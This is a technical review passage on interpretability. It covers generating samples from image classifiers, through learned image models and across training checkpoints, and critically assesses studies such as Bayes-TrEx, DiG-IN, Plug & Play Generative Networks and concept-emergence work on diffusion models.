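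The paper compares three versions of the method. Changing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent picture. The comparison shows that the layers matter, but it consists of single example images, with no scores or counts over many captions.

### Does CLIP contain generative knowledge?

Fort and Whitaker conclude that discriminative models contain rich generative knowledge. This is partly right, because nothing in the layers or the shifts describes a volcano, so the plume and the lava must come from CLIP. They also reconstructed images using only each image's list of numbers. The main objects, layout and colours often survived, even though the list had only 512 numbers and the original image had 150,528. The reconstruction can be compared with the original, and any features specific to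 the original that reappear must have come through the list.

But a generative model should also favour realistic images over static, and CLIP's score does not do this reliably. Fort and Whitaker note that noise-like patterns can match a caption almost perfectly, and Gupta and colleagues produced nearly blank pictures that outscored real photographs. CLIP has information about what volcanoes look like, but the search rules have to steer away from static, which can also score highly.

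Fort and Whitaker also point out that their images have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs, in which the power of a pattern falls with the square of its frequency. The layers could produce this balance without CLIP. A pattern that repeats f times across the picture can appear only in layers with more than about f pixels per side, and a layer with r pixels per side boosts it by about (224/r)². If the method uses every size from 1 to 224, as the paper's notation implies, these boosts add up to roughly 224²/f for coarse patterns. Power is the square of strength, so even a random gradient with equal strength at every frequency would produce power that falls as 1/f².

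For one set of pictures, Fort and Whitaker also supplemented the captions with "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" at a weight of 0.3, which pushes any subject towards polished computer graphics. They subtracted "multiple exposure" to prevent overlapping images. The dramatic lighting in these pictures may therefore come from the added terms rather than from how CLIP represents the subject.

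They also subtracted "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of 0.3 or 0.6, because CLIP otherwise tended to favour pictures that spelled out the subject. For diagnosis, this penalty removes one of the most interesting results. If a search for a volcano produces the written word "volcano", CLIP is matching the category to something people would not accept as an example of it. An experimenter who wants to learn which pictures CLIP matches to a category should leave the penalty out, even if the pictures look worse.

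Some CLIP models produced particularly bad pictures, and Fort and Whitaker found no obvious reason. They do not say which models failed or how well those models classified images. Until someone explains the failures, bad pictures from a checkpoint cannot show that it has learned little. Their claim that all discriminative models have hidden generative abilities goes beyond the evidence, since every picture they generated from a caption came from CLIP. Captions describe scenes, styles and relations between objects, so CLIP's training may have rewarded learning these more than training a classifier on a fixed list of categories would.

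### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Some differences between images also have no effect on a network's output. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The null space of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Since W(x + v) = Wx for any such v, x and x + v produce the same output from this layer and all later ones. A layer that turns 784 pixels into 10 numbers has a null space of at least 774 dimensions.

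In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a chosen output to an image. They first find logits that give the desired probabilities. At each layer, they then reverse the activation function, calculate an input that would give the required result, and add a random vector from the layer's null space, which leaves that result unchanged. Finally, they run the finished image through the network to check the output. The activation function must be reversible, which rules out the common ReLU.

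They tested the method on fully connected networks for handwritten digits with one, two and six layers, which were 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9% accurate. The networks assigned the intended digit a probability of at least 0.9 for every image shown. Images from the one-layer network looked slightly like digits, while those from the deeper networks looked like static. The layer-by-layer method cannot handle transformers, so for two of these they started from random images and used a numerical equation solver. The resulting images also looked like static, even for a network with 99.8% accuracy.

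Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the images become more random as networks become more complex. Their methods may have caused some of this randomness, because the layer-by-layer version adds random numbers at every layer and the equation solver starts from a random image. Each image is sound evidence of something the network accepts, but together the images do not show what most accepted images look like. The method also always chooses logits that average zero, so it misses images whose logits are all higher or lower by the same amount. It therefore does not generate every possible input for a given output, although the paper states that it does.

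The null space of the first layer helps explain why searches on such networks leave so much static behind. Changes in the null space do not affect the output, so the gradient has no component along them. A search that starts from static therefore leaves the static's null-space component unchanged unless a prior removes it. In the one-layer digit network, that component accounts for about 99% of the static's variance. An exact sampler would also draw this component from the prior, which would make it Gaussian noise if the reference is Gaussian.

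An experimenter can calculate the first layer's null space at every checkpoint from the weights alone. Any part of a category sample that lies in this null space must come from the prior, the starting image or the sampler's noise.

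## Sampling image classifiers through a learned image model

Image classifiers can give high scores to static, and simple rules such as a preference for smoothness exclude only some of it. A second network trained on photographs can capture much more of what makes a picture plausible, including the shapes of whole objects. Researchers can limit their search for high-scoring pictures to those this image model can produce. The results look far more like photographs, but the image model may add details that the classifier never learned, such as parts of a dog.

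### Searching through an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They adjusted the code rather than the pixels to maximize the classifier's score for a category. Two members of the team had trained the generator to rebuild ImageNet photographs from features calculated by the classifier CaffeNet. They also trained a second network to distinguish the rebuilt pictures from real ones, and trained the generator to make pictures that the second network would classify as real, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN).

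These pictures were realistic but varied little. Searches for a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, kept returning close-ups against a green background. To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the search as sampling. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) is proportional to p(x) p(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits in two:

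∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

Substituting this into MALA's proposal gives the three-term update described earlier, with terms for plausibility, category and noise. Nguyen and colleagues left out the accept-or-reject step, which requires p(x) itself, not just its gradient. They also gave each term its own multiplier.

The plausibility gradient comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise of standard deviation σ from its input. If R(x) is the cleaned-up version of x, then

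∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

For example, if a pixel follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser returns x/(1 + σ²). The formula then gives −x/(1 + σ²), which is close to the true gradient, −x, when σ is small.

Sampling pixels directly worked poorly, because the denoiser modelled photographs badly and the sampler moved slowly. Sampling the generator's codes worked better. The best version multiplied the category term by 1, the plausibility term by 10^−5 and the noise by 10^−17. A correct sampler with a step size of 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, whereas noise of 10^−17 is too small to change a number near 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. The method is therefore activation maximisation with a weak preference for plausible codes. It can produce varied pictures from different starting points, but the share of each kind of picture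 among the samples does not show its share of the category.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process with a classifier. The gradient for the noisy picture x_t at step t splits in the same way:

∇log p(x_t|y) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y|x_t)

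The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second. As *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) sets out, the classifier moves the average of the next, slightly cleaner picture from μ to

μ + wΣ∇log p(y|x_t)

where Σ is the variance of the noise added at that step and w is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule corresponds to w = 1, but researchers often give the classifier more weight because the pictures look better. *TR0N* (2023), which samples a generator's codes, also reports better results with weights that depart from Bayes' rule. According to *Generative Models* (2026), classifier guidance noticeably reduces the variety of the pictures.

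Classifier guidance is awkward for diagnosis because the classifier has to work on noisy pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol trained one on such pictures, and it may use different features from the ordinary classifier that an experimenter wants to examine. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also noted that following a classifier's gradient resembles an attempt to fool it. An image model reduces the risk of fooling the classifier but does not remove it. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier in their plug-and-play system with a captioning network, some unrecognisable pictures still scored highly for the requested caption.

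### Sampling at a chosen confidence

Sampling can also find images for which a classifier gives similar probabilities to two classes. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, tried this on drawings of a triangle on top of a rectangle. Wide rectangles with short triangles looked like houses, and narrow ones with tall triangles looked like rockets. MCMC sampled the three numbers that defined each drawing. The classifier was 97.3% accurate. Its average confidence was 94.9% for both the drawings sampled as confident houses and those sampled as confident rockets, and 51.0% for drawings sampled for an even split. Many of the even-split drawings had proportions between those of a house and a rocket.

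Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, extended this to other kinds of picture. To find pictures that a classifier assigns to a category with probability c, they sampled from

p(x | target c) ∝ p(x) exp(−(c − f(x))² / (2σ²))

where f(x) is the classifier's probability for the category and σ is 0.05. This is Nobandegani and Shultz's distance definition with an explicit input prior and a sharpness β of 1/(2σ²), or 200.

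One test used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The experimenters could specify which scenes were possible, so they did not need a learned image model. If they left out all spheres, the classifier had to be wrong whenever it confidently labelled a scene as containing one. The sampler found a scene of cubes and cylinders that the classifier gave a 97.1% probability of containing one sphere. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder, and removing that cylinder reduced the probability to 0.1%.

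The sampler also found confident mistakes that were missing from the test set. The classifier did not wrongly report two cylinders with high confidence on any of the 15,000 CLEVR test scenes, but the sampler produced scenes where it did. On handwritten digits, the test set contained 84 confident errors, but 60 of them were mislabelled images. The test set had images that left the classifier undecided between two digits for only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, while the sampler found such images for 38.

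A comparison of two digit classifiers is less convincing. One had learned only from photographs of house numbers, and the other had also adapted to unlabelled handwritten digits. The adapted classifier was more accurate on handwritten digits overall (71% against 61%) but less accurate on samples it classified with high confidence (72% against 80%). Booth and colleagues took this as a sign of overconfidence. But they labelled only 100 samples for each classifier, and chance alone could produce an 8-point gap.

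The sampler found many digits that the classifier was undecided about when it used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of image model that tends to produce blurry pictures, but few when it used a sharper GAN. Either the GAN was hard to sample or the classifier was rarely undecided about sharp digits. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to split its probability evenly between a digit and the next one up. Sampling with the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs, and they concluded that the original classifier was rarely undecided about sharp digits. This shows that the GAN does not prevent sampling altogether, but the test was much easier than the original task. The new classifier was undecided between 0 and 1 for every normal 0, so the sampler did not have to find a small region of undecided cases.

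### Finding spurious features

Sampling codes with MCMC is harder when the codes are long, and Booth and colleagues limited their method to short ones. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used gradients to search the pictures that Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, can generate. They removed the randomness from its denoising steps, so that the starting noise and the text settings determine the finished picture. The program can then calculate how to change each of them to raise the classifier's score. The classifier receives only finished pictures, so it does not need special training on noise.

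One search looks for pictures that CLIP and a ConvNeXt classifier trained on ImageNet label differently. CLIP chooses the category name that best matches a picture. The search produced pictures of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it labelled "wooden spoon". CLIP seemed to be responding to parts of the category names.

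Augustin and colleagues confirmed these errors by finding similar real pictures in LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. The bridges are the clearest case because ImageNet has a separate category, "viaduct", for stone arch bridges. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. The waffles are weaker evidence of an error because ImageNet has no waffle category, so none of the available labels was correct.

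Augustin and colleagues also examined single units in the last layer before the output, some of which earlier researchers had marked as responding to spurious features. When they altered a photograph of a fiddler crab to raise the activity of one such unit, more sand appeared. Lowering the activity removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly changed. A unit for the prairie chicken, a type of grouse, responded to dry grass in the same way.

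They measured the share of each unit's activity that came from outside the object. It was between 77% and 86% for four units marked as spurious and between 31% and 50% for four others. Their search discouraged changes to the object, which probably raised all eight shares but cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups.

In the strongest example, the researchers started with pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and strengthened a combination of features that their group had previously linked to sharks. The surface of the water changed and the classifier labeled the pictures "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared. The image model drew the new water, but the classifier's response shows that it can give this label without a shark in the picture.

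Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later searched for disagreements in a similar way. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, they guided a diffusion model towards digits that two classifiers would read differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. They showed 19,943 generated digits to 246 people. For about 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. But before the researchers trained one classifier, VGG, on people's answers, its uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.08 with people's uncertainty. The method may therefore have produced pictures that are ambiguous to people without revealing much about what makes a picture ambiguous to the classifier. The correlation may also be low because the search chose ambiguous pictures, which leaves less variation to compare.

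### Separating the classifier from the image model

Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their fur. In photographs, dog fur usually comes with a head and legs, so samples from an accurate image model usually will too. If 99% of photographs with such fur show a whole dog, then 99% of the samples will show one, compared with 100% for a classifier that requires a whole dog. In a set of 100 independent samples from the fur classifier, there is a 37% chance that every picture shows a whole dog. Such a set would not show whether the classifier uses legs, even though the samples are accurate.

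In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful image model may make misleading pictures more likely. Features missing from the pictures are often more informative than those present. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to search for pictures that a captioning network would describe as a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches without birds. The generator could draw birds, so it probably wasn't the reason the birds were missing. They then edited a bird out of a real photograph, and the captioning network still described a bird.

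One way to test how much the classifier contributes to the generated images is to train it on altered pictures and keep the image model fixed. In their paper on preferred inputs, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet categories and 1,000 altered copies. For the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. Searches for the altered categories returned cut-up objects, swapped colours and blurred details. The image model had learned only from normal photographs, so these features must have come from the classifiers.

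Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that the whole objects in their ordinary pictures came from the classifier rather than the generator, but the experiment does not establish this. The classifier trained on cut-up pictures had to tell a whole dog from a rearranged one, so its training rewarded learning how the parts fit together. Training only on the ordinary categories rewards this much less. The experiment shows that the generator's pictures can reflect this knowledge when a classifier has it, but not that ordinary classifiers have it.

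In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues kept CaffeNet fixed and changed the generator. Generators built from CaffeNet's earlier layers usually produced repeated fragments of objects, while those built from later layers produced whole objects. Because the classifier did not change, the difference came from the generators or from how easy they were to search. The whole objects are therefore weak evidence that CaffeNet requires whole objects. A feature that appears with several independently trained image models would be stronger evidence, although models trained on similar photographs could all add the same details, such as legs on a furry animal, even if the classifier does not require them.

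The classifier and the image model may also share features. Nguyen and colleagues used generators built from CaffeNet's features, and picture quality fell when they used these generators to examine GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different designs. The worse pictures do not show that GoogLeNet and ResNet had learned less.

One control is to run the same search on a classifier with random weights. If the search still produces a dog, the dog must come from a source other than the classifier's training, such as the image model or its prompt. This control is especially important for DiG-IN, whose disagreement searches begin with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the category name. Stable Diffusion can draw a dog from that prompt before the classifier has any influence. An experimenter should use the same prompt, starting noise and number of steps for both classifiers, then look for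 features that appear only with the trained one. Repeating both searches with a prompt that does not name the category would show how much the name contributes.

Comparing trained classifiers from the same starting point is also useful. Augustin and colleagues did this with four ImageNet classifiers and found that the choice of classifier could strongly affect the picture. Their procedure has no random steps after the start, so these differences came from the classifiers, but a feature common to all four pictures could still come from Stable Diffusion. The image model can also hide a classifier's weakness if it cannot generate the pictures that would expose it. For example, Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with the dog breed, and one search for a Clumber spaniel began with a picture of a person.

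### Samples pushed away from other categories

Even a perfect classifier and a perfect image model can give atypical samples if the classifier has too much weight. For the two normal distributions used earlier, centred at −1 and +1, sampling from p(x) p(y|x)^10 instead of p(x) p(y|x) with the true input prior moves the mean of category 1 from 1 to 1.84 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.68. The gradient of log p(y=1|x) is 2(1 − sigmoid(2x)), which is positive everywhere, so it pushes samples away from category 0 even when they are already at the centre of category 1, and only the input prior pulls them back.

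Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, saw a similar effect in a small experiment. They placed two categories on short line segments in a plane, one centred at 0 and the other at 4, and added the same kind of noise to both. They trained a diffusion model on the points and generated examples of the second category with classifier-free guidance, which replaces the separate classifier with the difference between a diffusion model's gradients with and without the category label. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of log p(y|x). The guidance mainly moved the points away from the first category rather than towards the line at the centre of their own.

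A strongly guided picture may therefore exaggerate whatever separates a category from its neighbours. This exaggeration can help an experimenter find which differences a classifier uses, but it also makes the picture a poor guide to what a typical member of the category looks like.

Xu and colleagues proposed a different way to find the centre. They run the diffusion process backwards from a real example to a partly noisy version, then find the changes that most affect the model's internal features while the category label stays fixed. They treat these changes as irrelevant to the category, remove them, and denoise the result to get a "canonical sample". In the small experiment, this moved most points onto a line inside the correct category.

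On photographs, the method aims to keep the object and remove its surroundings. For example, a tench is a fish often photographed with the angler who caught it, and the method treats the angler as irrelevant. But canonical samples show what the diffusion model has learned about a category, not what a separate classifier has learned. They are also poorly suited to finding spurious features. If a model had learned to recognise tench by the angler, the method could remove the feature that an experimenter needs to see.

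## Samples drawn at successive checkpoints

A generative classifier is the easiest kind of network to sample during training because it produces examples of each category without an outside image model. Li and colleagues sampled one at several checkpoints as it learned to distinguish blond people from others in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Very few of its blond people are men, so classifiers tend to treat a male face as evidence against "blond", much as they treat water as evidence for "waterbird".

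### Blond men in CelebA

The classifier was a diffusion model. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues gave it the same starting noise and removed the noise with a deterministic procedure. A fixed, pretrained autoencoder then turned the result into pixels. Any difference between images from two checkpoints therefore came from changes to the model's weights during training.

The earliest sample had obvious artefacts, although the classifier's average accuracy over the two categories was already 90%. The model's denoising loss on held-out photographs was a better guide to accuracy than the look of its samples. On Waterbirds, this loss rose and accuracy fell when the model overfitted.

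The last checkpoint produced a blond man. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had made blond men more probable and had weakened the link between hair colour and gender. This fits their reported accuracy for the worst combination of hair and gender, 69.4% for the generative classifier and 50.5% for a standard discriminative one.

Fixed noise makes such a change easy to see, but one example does not show whether the share of men has changed. Training could change the image from this noise from a woman to a man and the image from other noise from a man to a woman, leaving the share the same. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 noise inputs give a blond man at an early checkpoint and 70 do at a later one, with 30 changing to men and 10 changing to women. The increase of 20 has a standard error of about 6, compared with about 11 if each checkpoint had used different noise. Shared noise is therefore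 worth using, but only if the results are counted, and Li and colleagues report no counts.

### What a generated feature proves

To explain how a classifier with poor samples can be accurate, Li and colleagues mix each category's distribution with another distribution that is the same for every category:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

The second term adds the same amount to every category, so the category with the highest density at x stays the same. With λ = 0.01, 99% of the samples come from p_other, which could be television static or pictures of bridges, and the classifier still gives every photograph the same label as before.

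The argument depends on the categories being equally common, because Bayes' rule multiplies the shared term by p(y) and so favours the more common category. The mixture also lowers the classifier's confidence. If a photograph is three times as probable under "blond" as under "not blond", the original classifier gives "blond" a probability of 75%. With λ = 0.01 and p_other equal to the smaller of the two densities, that falls to 50.5%. This change does not affect accuracy, so detecting it requires a score that takes confidence into account.

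Li and colleagues also write that generating a feature is "sufficient but not necessary" to show that the classifier uses it. They are right that it isn't necessary, since the mixture can hide a feature that the classifier relies on. But it isn't sufficient either. If p_other consists of photographs of people in sunglasses, nearly every sample from either category shows sunglasses, even though they play no part in the classification. An experimenter therefore has to compare samples between categories and discount the features they share.

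A toy problem in the same paper illustrates how even a large difference between categories can mislead. The categories are y = +1 and y = −1. A core feature follows a normal distribution centred at y with a standard deviation of 0.15. A spurious feature equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size, and many other features are noise. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each category and classifies by Bayes' rule. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands of examples.

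Samples from the LDA model show how often the spurious feature appears in each category, but not how much the model relies on it to classify. With plenty of data, LDA gives the spurious feature a mean of 0.8B and a standard deviation of 0.6B in category +1, so it is positive in 91% of samples from that category and 9% of samples from the other. Yet it typically adds only 4.4 to the log odds of the category, compared with 89 for the core feature. If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, the core feature adds only 5.6 and the spurious feature matters almost as much, although it is positive just as often in the samples.

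The opposite error, missing a feature that the classifier uses, is also possible. In exclusive-or, each input has the same distribution in both categories, although the classifier needs both inputs. A more direct test is to change one feature of a sample, keep the rest the same, and classify it again. For CelebA, that would mean changing a generated blond woman into a man with the same hair.

### The order in which concepts appear

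In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues counted features in generated samples throughout training. They trained diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of single objects that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training set covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in only one property. After every pass through the training data (an epoch), they generated 50 images for each of the eight combinations and used three simple classifiers to identify the shape, colour and size.

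The samples had roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch. Their colours remained strongly biased towards red, the most common colour in the training set, until the 10th. Around the 20th epoch, the model began to draw blue objects in unseen combinations that differ from a training combination in one property. The small blue triangle, which differs in two properties, appeared suddenly around the 40th epoch.

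Some of that suddenness comes from the score, which multiplies the three classifiers' probabilities. If shape and size are certain and the probability of the right colour is 0.1, the product is 0.1 while the average is 0.7. The product rises sharply when the model learns the last property. The three separate curves are more useful for diagnosis because they show that the model learned colour last.

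The samples also showed that a model had learned a false rule. In another training set, all the small objects were triangles. When Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on data that included a missing combination either failed to correct the error or overwrote what the model had learned before.

Colour isn't always the last property a model learns. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) varied each property's "concept signal", which is how much the property changes the image. The model learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more, and size faster when large and small differed more. When asked for a combination it hadn't seen, the model at first got only the property with the stronger signal right and copied the other from its training images. The order in which properties appear in samples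 therefore depends heavily on the training images and may differ between datasets.

Both experiments used classifiers trained on the diffusion model's own training images. These classifiers had never seen the combinations that mattered most, so they could mislabel those images. The objects are so simple that a glance at the images is enough to check the labels. The risk of error is greater with photographs of faces, where Okawa and colleagues found a similar but less regular order.

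### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A feature missing from the samples can also give the wrong impression of what a checkpoint has learned. Park and colleagues trained five models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted each checkpoint for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did.

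They then tried two other ways of asking. One exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by replacing red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The other added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt. Both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onward.

These methods failed before about 6,000 steps, even though the same push was available, so the model must have learned something by then that made the push effective. The methods therefore did not supply the blue by themselves. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, the combined model began to succeed at about the same time as the two other methods. After that, the model mostly still had to learn how to connect the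 prompt to an ability it already had.

The gap between when a model learns an ability and when its ordinary samples show it can be much longer. A model trained on CelebA images with no women in hats did not generate one from an ordinary prompt in 2 million steps. Changing its internal representation did produce women in hats, with success rising from about 500,000 steps. An experimenter who relied on ordinary samples would have dated this ability at least 1.5 million steps too late.

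### Broad shapes or local patches first

Measuring the statistics of samples can also show the order of learning, without naming any concepts. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, found the directions in which the training images vary and ranked them by variance. For faces, the directions with the highest variance describe overall shape, and those with the lowest describe fine texture. They then generated images at successive checkpoints and measured the variance of these images in each direction. They defined a direction's emergence time as the training step when this variance reached the geometric mean of its initial and final values.

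Their theory covers a linear network that removes noise of standard deviation σ. Its error in a direction with variance λ shrinks as

exp(−2ητ(σ² + λ))

where η is the learning rate and τ the training time. High-variance directions therefore converge first. After accounting for all the noise levels used in generating an image, Wang and Pehlevan found that the emergence time is proportional to λ^(−α), with α close to 1. They then measured α in practical networks.

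| Network and training data | α | Delay if the variance is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | About 1 | 10 times |
| Fully connected, 512-dimensional Gaussian data | 1.05 to 1.13 | 11 to 13 times |
| Fully connected, faces, directions gaining variance | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Fully connected, faces, directions losing variance | 0.35 | 2.2 times |
| Convolutional, faces | About 0 | None |

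In the fully connected network, blurry outlines of faces emerged early and details followed. The convolutional network, a standard design for image diffusion, first produced small coherent patches with no outline of a face. Both networks learned from the same images, so their design changed the order. The ordering was much stronger in narrow convolutional networks with 4 channels than in those with 128.

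Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, also found that models learn local structure first. They used an artificial grammar that builds sentences through several levels. Each symbol has m possible expansions, each a short string of symbols from the level below. Because they knew the rules, they could check at which levels each of 1,024 generated sentences followed them. The models learned the lowest level first, and each higher level needed about m times as much data as the one below it. Models trained on intermediate amounts of data produced sentences that were correct in every small stretch but not as a whole.

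The same team trained a text diffusion model on about 10 billion tokens of web text and generated about a million tokens at each checkpoint. After 70 million training tokens, the generated tokens were unrelated to each other. After a billion, nearby words fitted together, but sentences did not make sense. By the end of training, words were related over much longer distances. This model was a transformer, so convolutional networks are not the only ones that learn local structure first.

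For photographs, Favero and colleagues generated 10,000 images at each checkpoint and compared them with real ones using the layers of a separate image classifier. The generated images matched real ones in the early layers first and in the deeper layers later. This is weaker evidence than the grammar results, because nobody knows exactly what each layer of the classifier measures. Deeper layers may just be more sensitive to any remaining flaws in an image.

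A convincing sample from a late checkpoint may be a copy of a training image. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes the avoidance of copying to training dynamics. If so, the risk depends on when training stops. Favero and colleagues stopped training their grammar models when the validation loss levelled off or began to rise, and routinely checked that the models had not memorised their data. A checkpoint study should search the training set for close matches to its samples, since a copied photograph of a blond man is poor evidence that the model has learned to separate hair colour from gender.

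### Tracking a classifier with real images

All these results come from networks trained to generate samples. The 2017 proposal concerned discriminative classifiers, for which there is very little direct evidence. Lewis, Yu and colleagues, and Grathwohl and colleagues all generated samples during training, but none compared successive checkpoints to find out what the network had learned in between.

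Researchers have more often tracked classifiers with real images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined an ImageNet classifier at eight points between epochs 1 and 64. For each of a random set of features, they found the training image that activated it most and projected that activation back to the pixels to show which parts of the image were responsible. Features in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus stress that these projections are not samples from the model. Some apparent jumps between epochs occurred only because a different image had come to activate the feature most.

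*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes each unit of a classifier by the ten images that activate it most. Its system, ConceptEvo, places units that respond to similar images close together on a shared map, even if the units come from different epochs or networks. In a test, 260 people could usually tell which units belonged together and which one did not.

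The system also found an association that nobody had asked about. As one network learned the category "bow tie", some of the helpful changes were in units that came to respond to hands, necks and faces. The researchers then looked at the training photographs and found that over 70% showed a person wearing the tie. Category samples are meant to reveal this kind of association, but the system found it without a sampler or input prior.

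ConceptEvo tested its ranking of important changes by replacing the activity of selected units at a later checkpoint with their activity at an earlier one, then measuring accuracy. Undoing the changes it ranked as most important reduced accuracy the most. The work on samples at successive checkpoints includes no comparable test for classification.

Two studies from 2026 follow features instead of units. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any image. They counted the features that responded mainly to one ImageNet category.

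| Epoch | Active features | Specific to one category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) |

Most of the increase in the percentage came in the first 100 epochs. The study followed a single training run on ImageNet, so the figures may partly reflect that run's random start.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose 55,296 output features are sparse from the start. At 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training, they listed the images and words that most activated each feature. Some features changed meaning completely. One first responded to red fruit and assorted animals, then to rose hips, and finally to dog roses and their hips. Another responded first to "goatee", then to Ryan Gosling, and then to David Beckham.

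A feature with the same number can represent different things at two checkpoints. Category samples avoid this problem because the output for "cow" means "cow" throughout training. They can also reveal inputs that no collection of photographs contains, such as static that a classifier accepts as a cow. Features also appear together in real photographs, so a picture of a man in a bow tie doesn't show whether a network responds to the tie or the neck. But nothing in a real photograph comes from a sampler or an image model, so a feature that appears in both a category's samples and its highest-scoring photographs is more credible than one that appears only in the samples.

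### When only the confidence has changed

Suppose a network with two categories classifies every training example correctly. If the correct logit exceeds the other by m, the training loss for that example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls from 0.127 at m = 2 to 0.018 at m = 4. Doubling the weights and biases that produce the logits doubles every gap, so larger weights keep reducing the loss after the predicted labels have stopped changing.

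This growth changes the samples. In the linear network described earlier, doubling the weights doubles the template but changes no label. The size of the effect depends on how the category distribution is defined. For the two normal categories centred at −1 and +1, with logits of x and −x, doubling both logits leaves the boundary at zero. The mean of category 1 moves from 1 to 2 if the distribution is defined by tilting a standard normal reference. It moves only from 1 to 1.12 under Bayes' rule with the true input prior, because a probability cannot exceed one, however large the logits become.

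An experimenter can remove the effect by dividing each checkpoint's logits by a number T before sampling, with T chosen separately for each checkpoint so that all of them have the same average confidence on a fixed set of photographs. In the example, T = 2 restores the original samples exactly.

Matching can also hide real learning. A network that has learned to recognise cows from behind will be confident about more photographs, so matching its average confidence would weaken its response to all cows. It is safer to match on photographs that all the checkpoints classify correctly, and then repeat the sampling with T halved and doubled. A change that disappears at some of these settings may be due to confidence alone.

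### A matched comparison

The input prior, image model, prompt and list of starting noises should stay the same at every checkpoint. The step size may vary with an exact method such as MALA, if the sampler has time to converge. Most searches for images stop long before convergence, so the step size and number of steps affect the picture and have to stay fixed too. Doubling the run length at one or two checkpoints is a useful check. If the samples change noticeably, differences between checkpoints may come from the sampler.

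The comparison also needs samples from before training began. The network's starting weights are a better baseline than a fresh random network, because they can still affect the average logit after many thousands of steps. Any feature present in the baseline samples came from the prior, the noise or the random starting weights.

Several training runs are essential because models trained with the same data and settings can turn out differently. In Park and colleagues' five runs, some models succeeded with ordinary prompts and others failed. A thousand samples from one run describe that run precisely but give little information about the next. If two features are equally likely to appear first, the chance that five runs all show a predicted order is 1 in 32.

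With ten checkpoints, five runs, two categories and 1,000 starting noises, this design produces 100,000 samples. People could judge a random tenth of them, recording which features they see without knowing which checkpoint or category a picture came from. Researchers should then compare the two categories at each checkpoint before comparing checkpoints.

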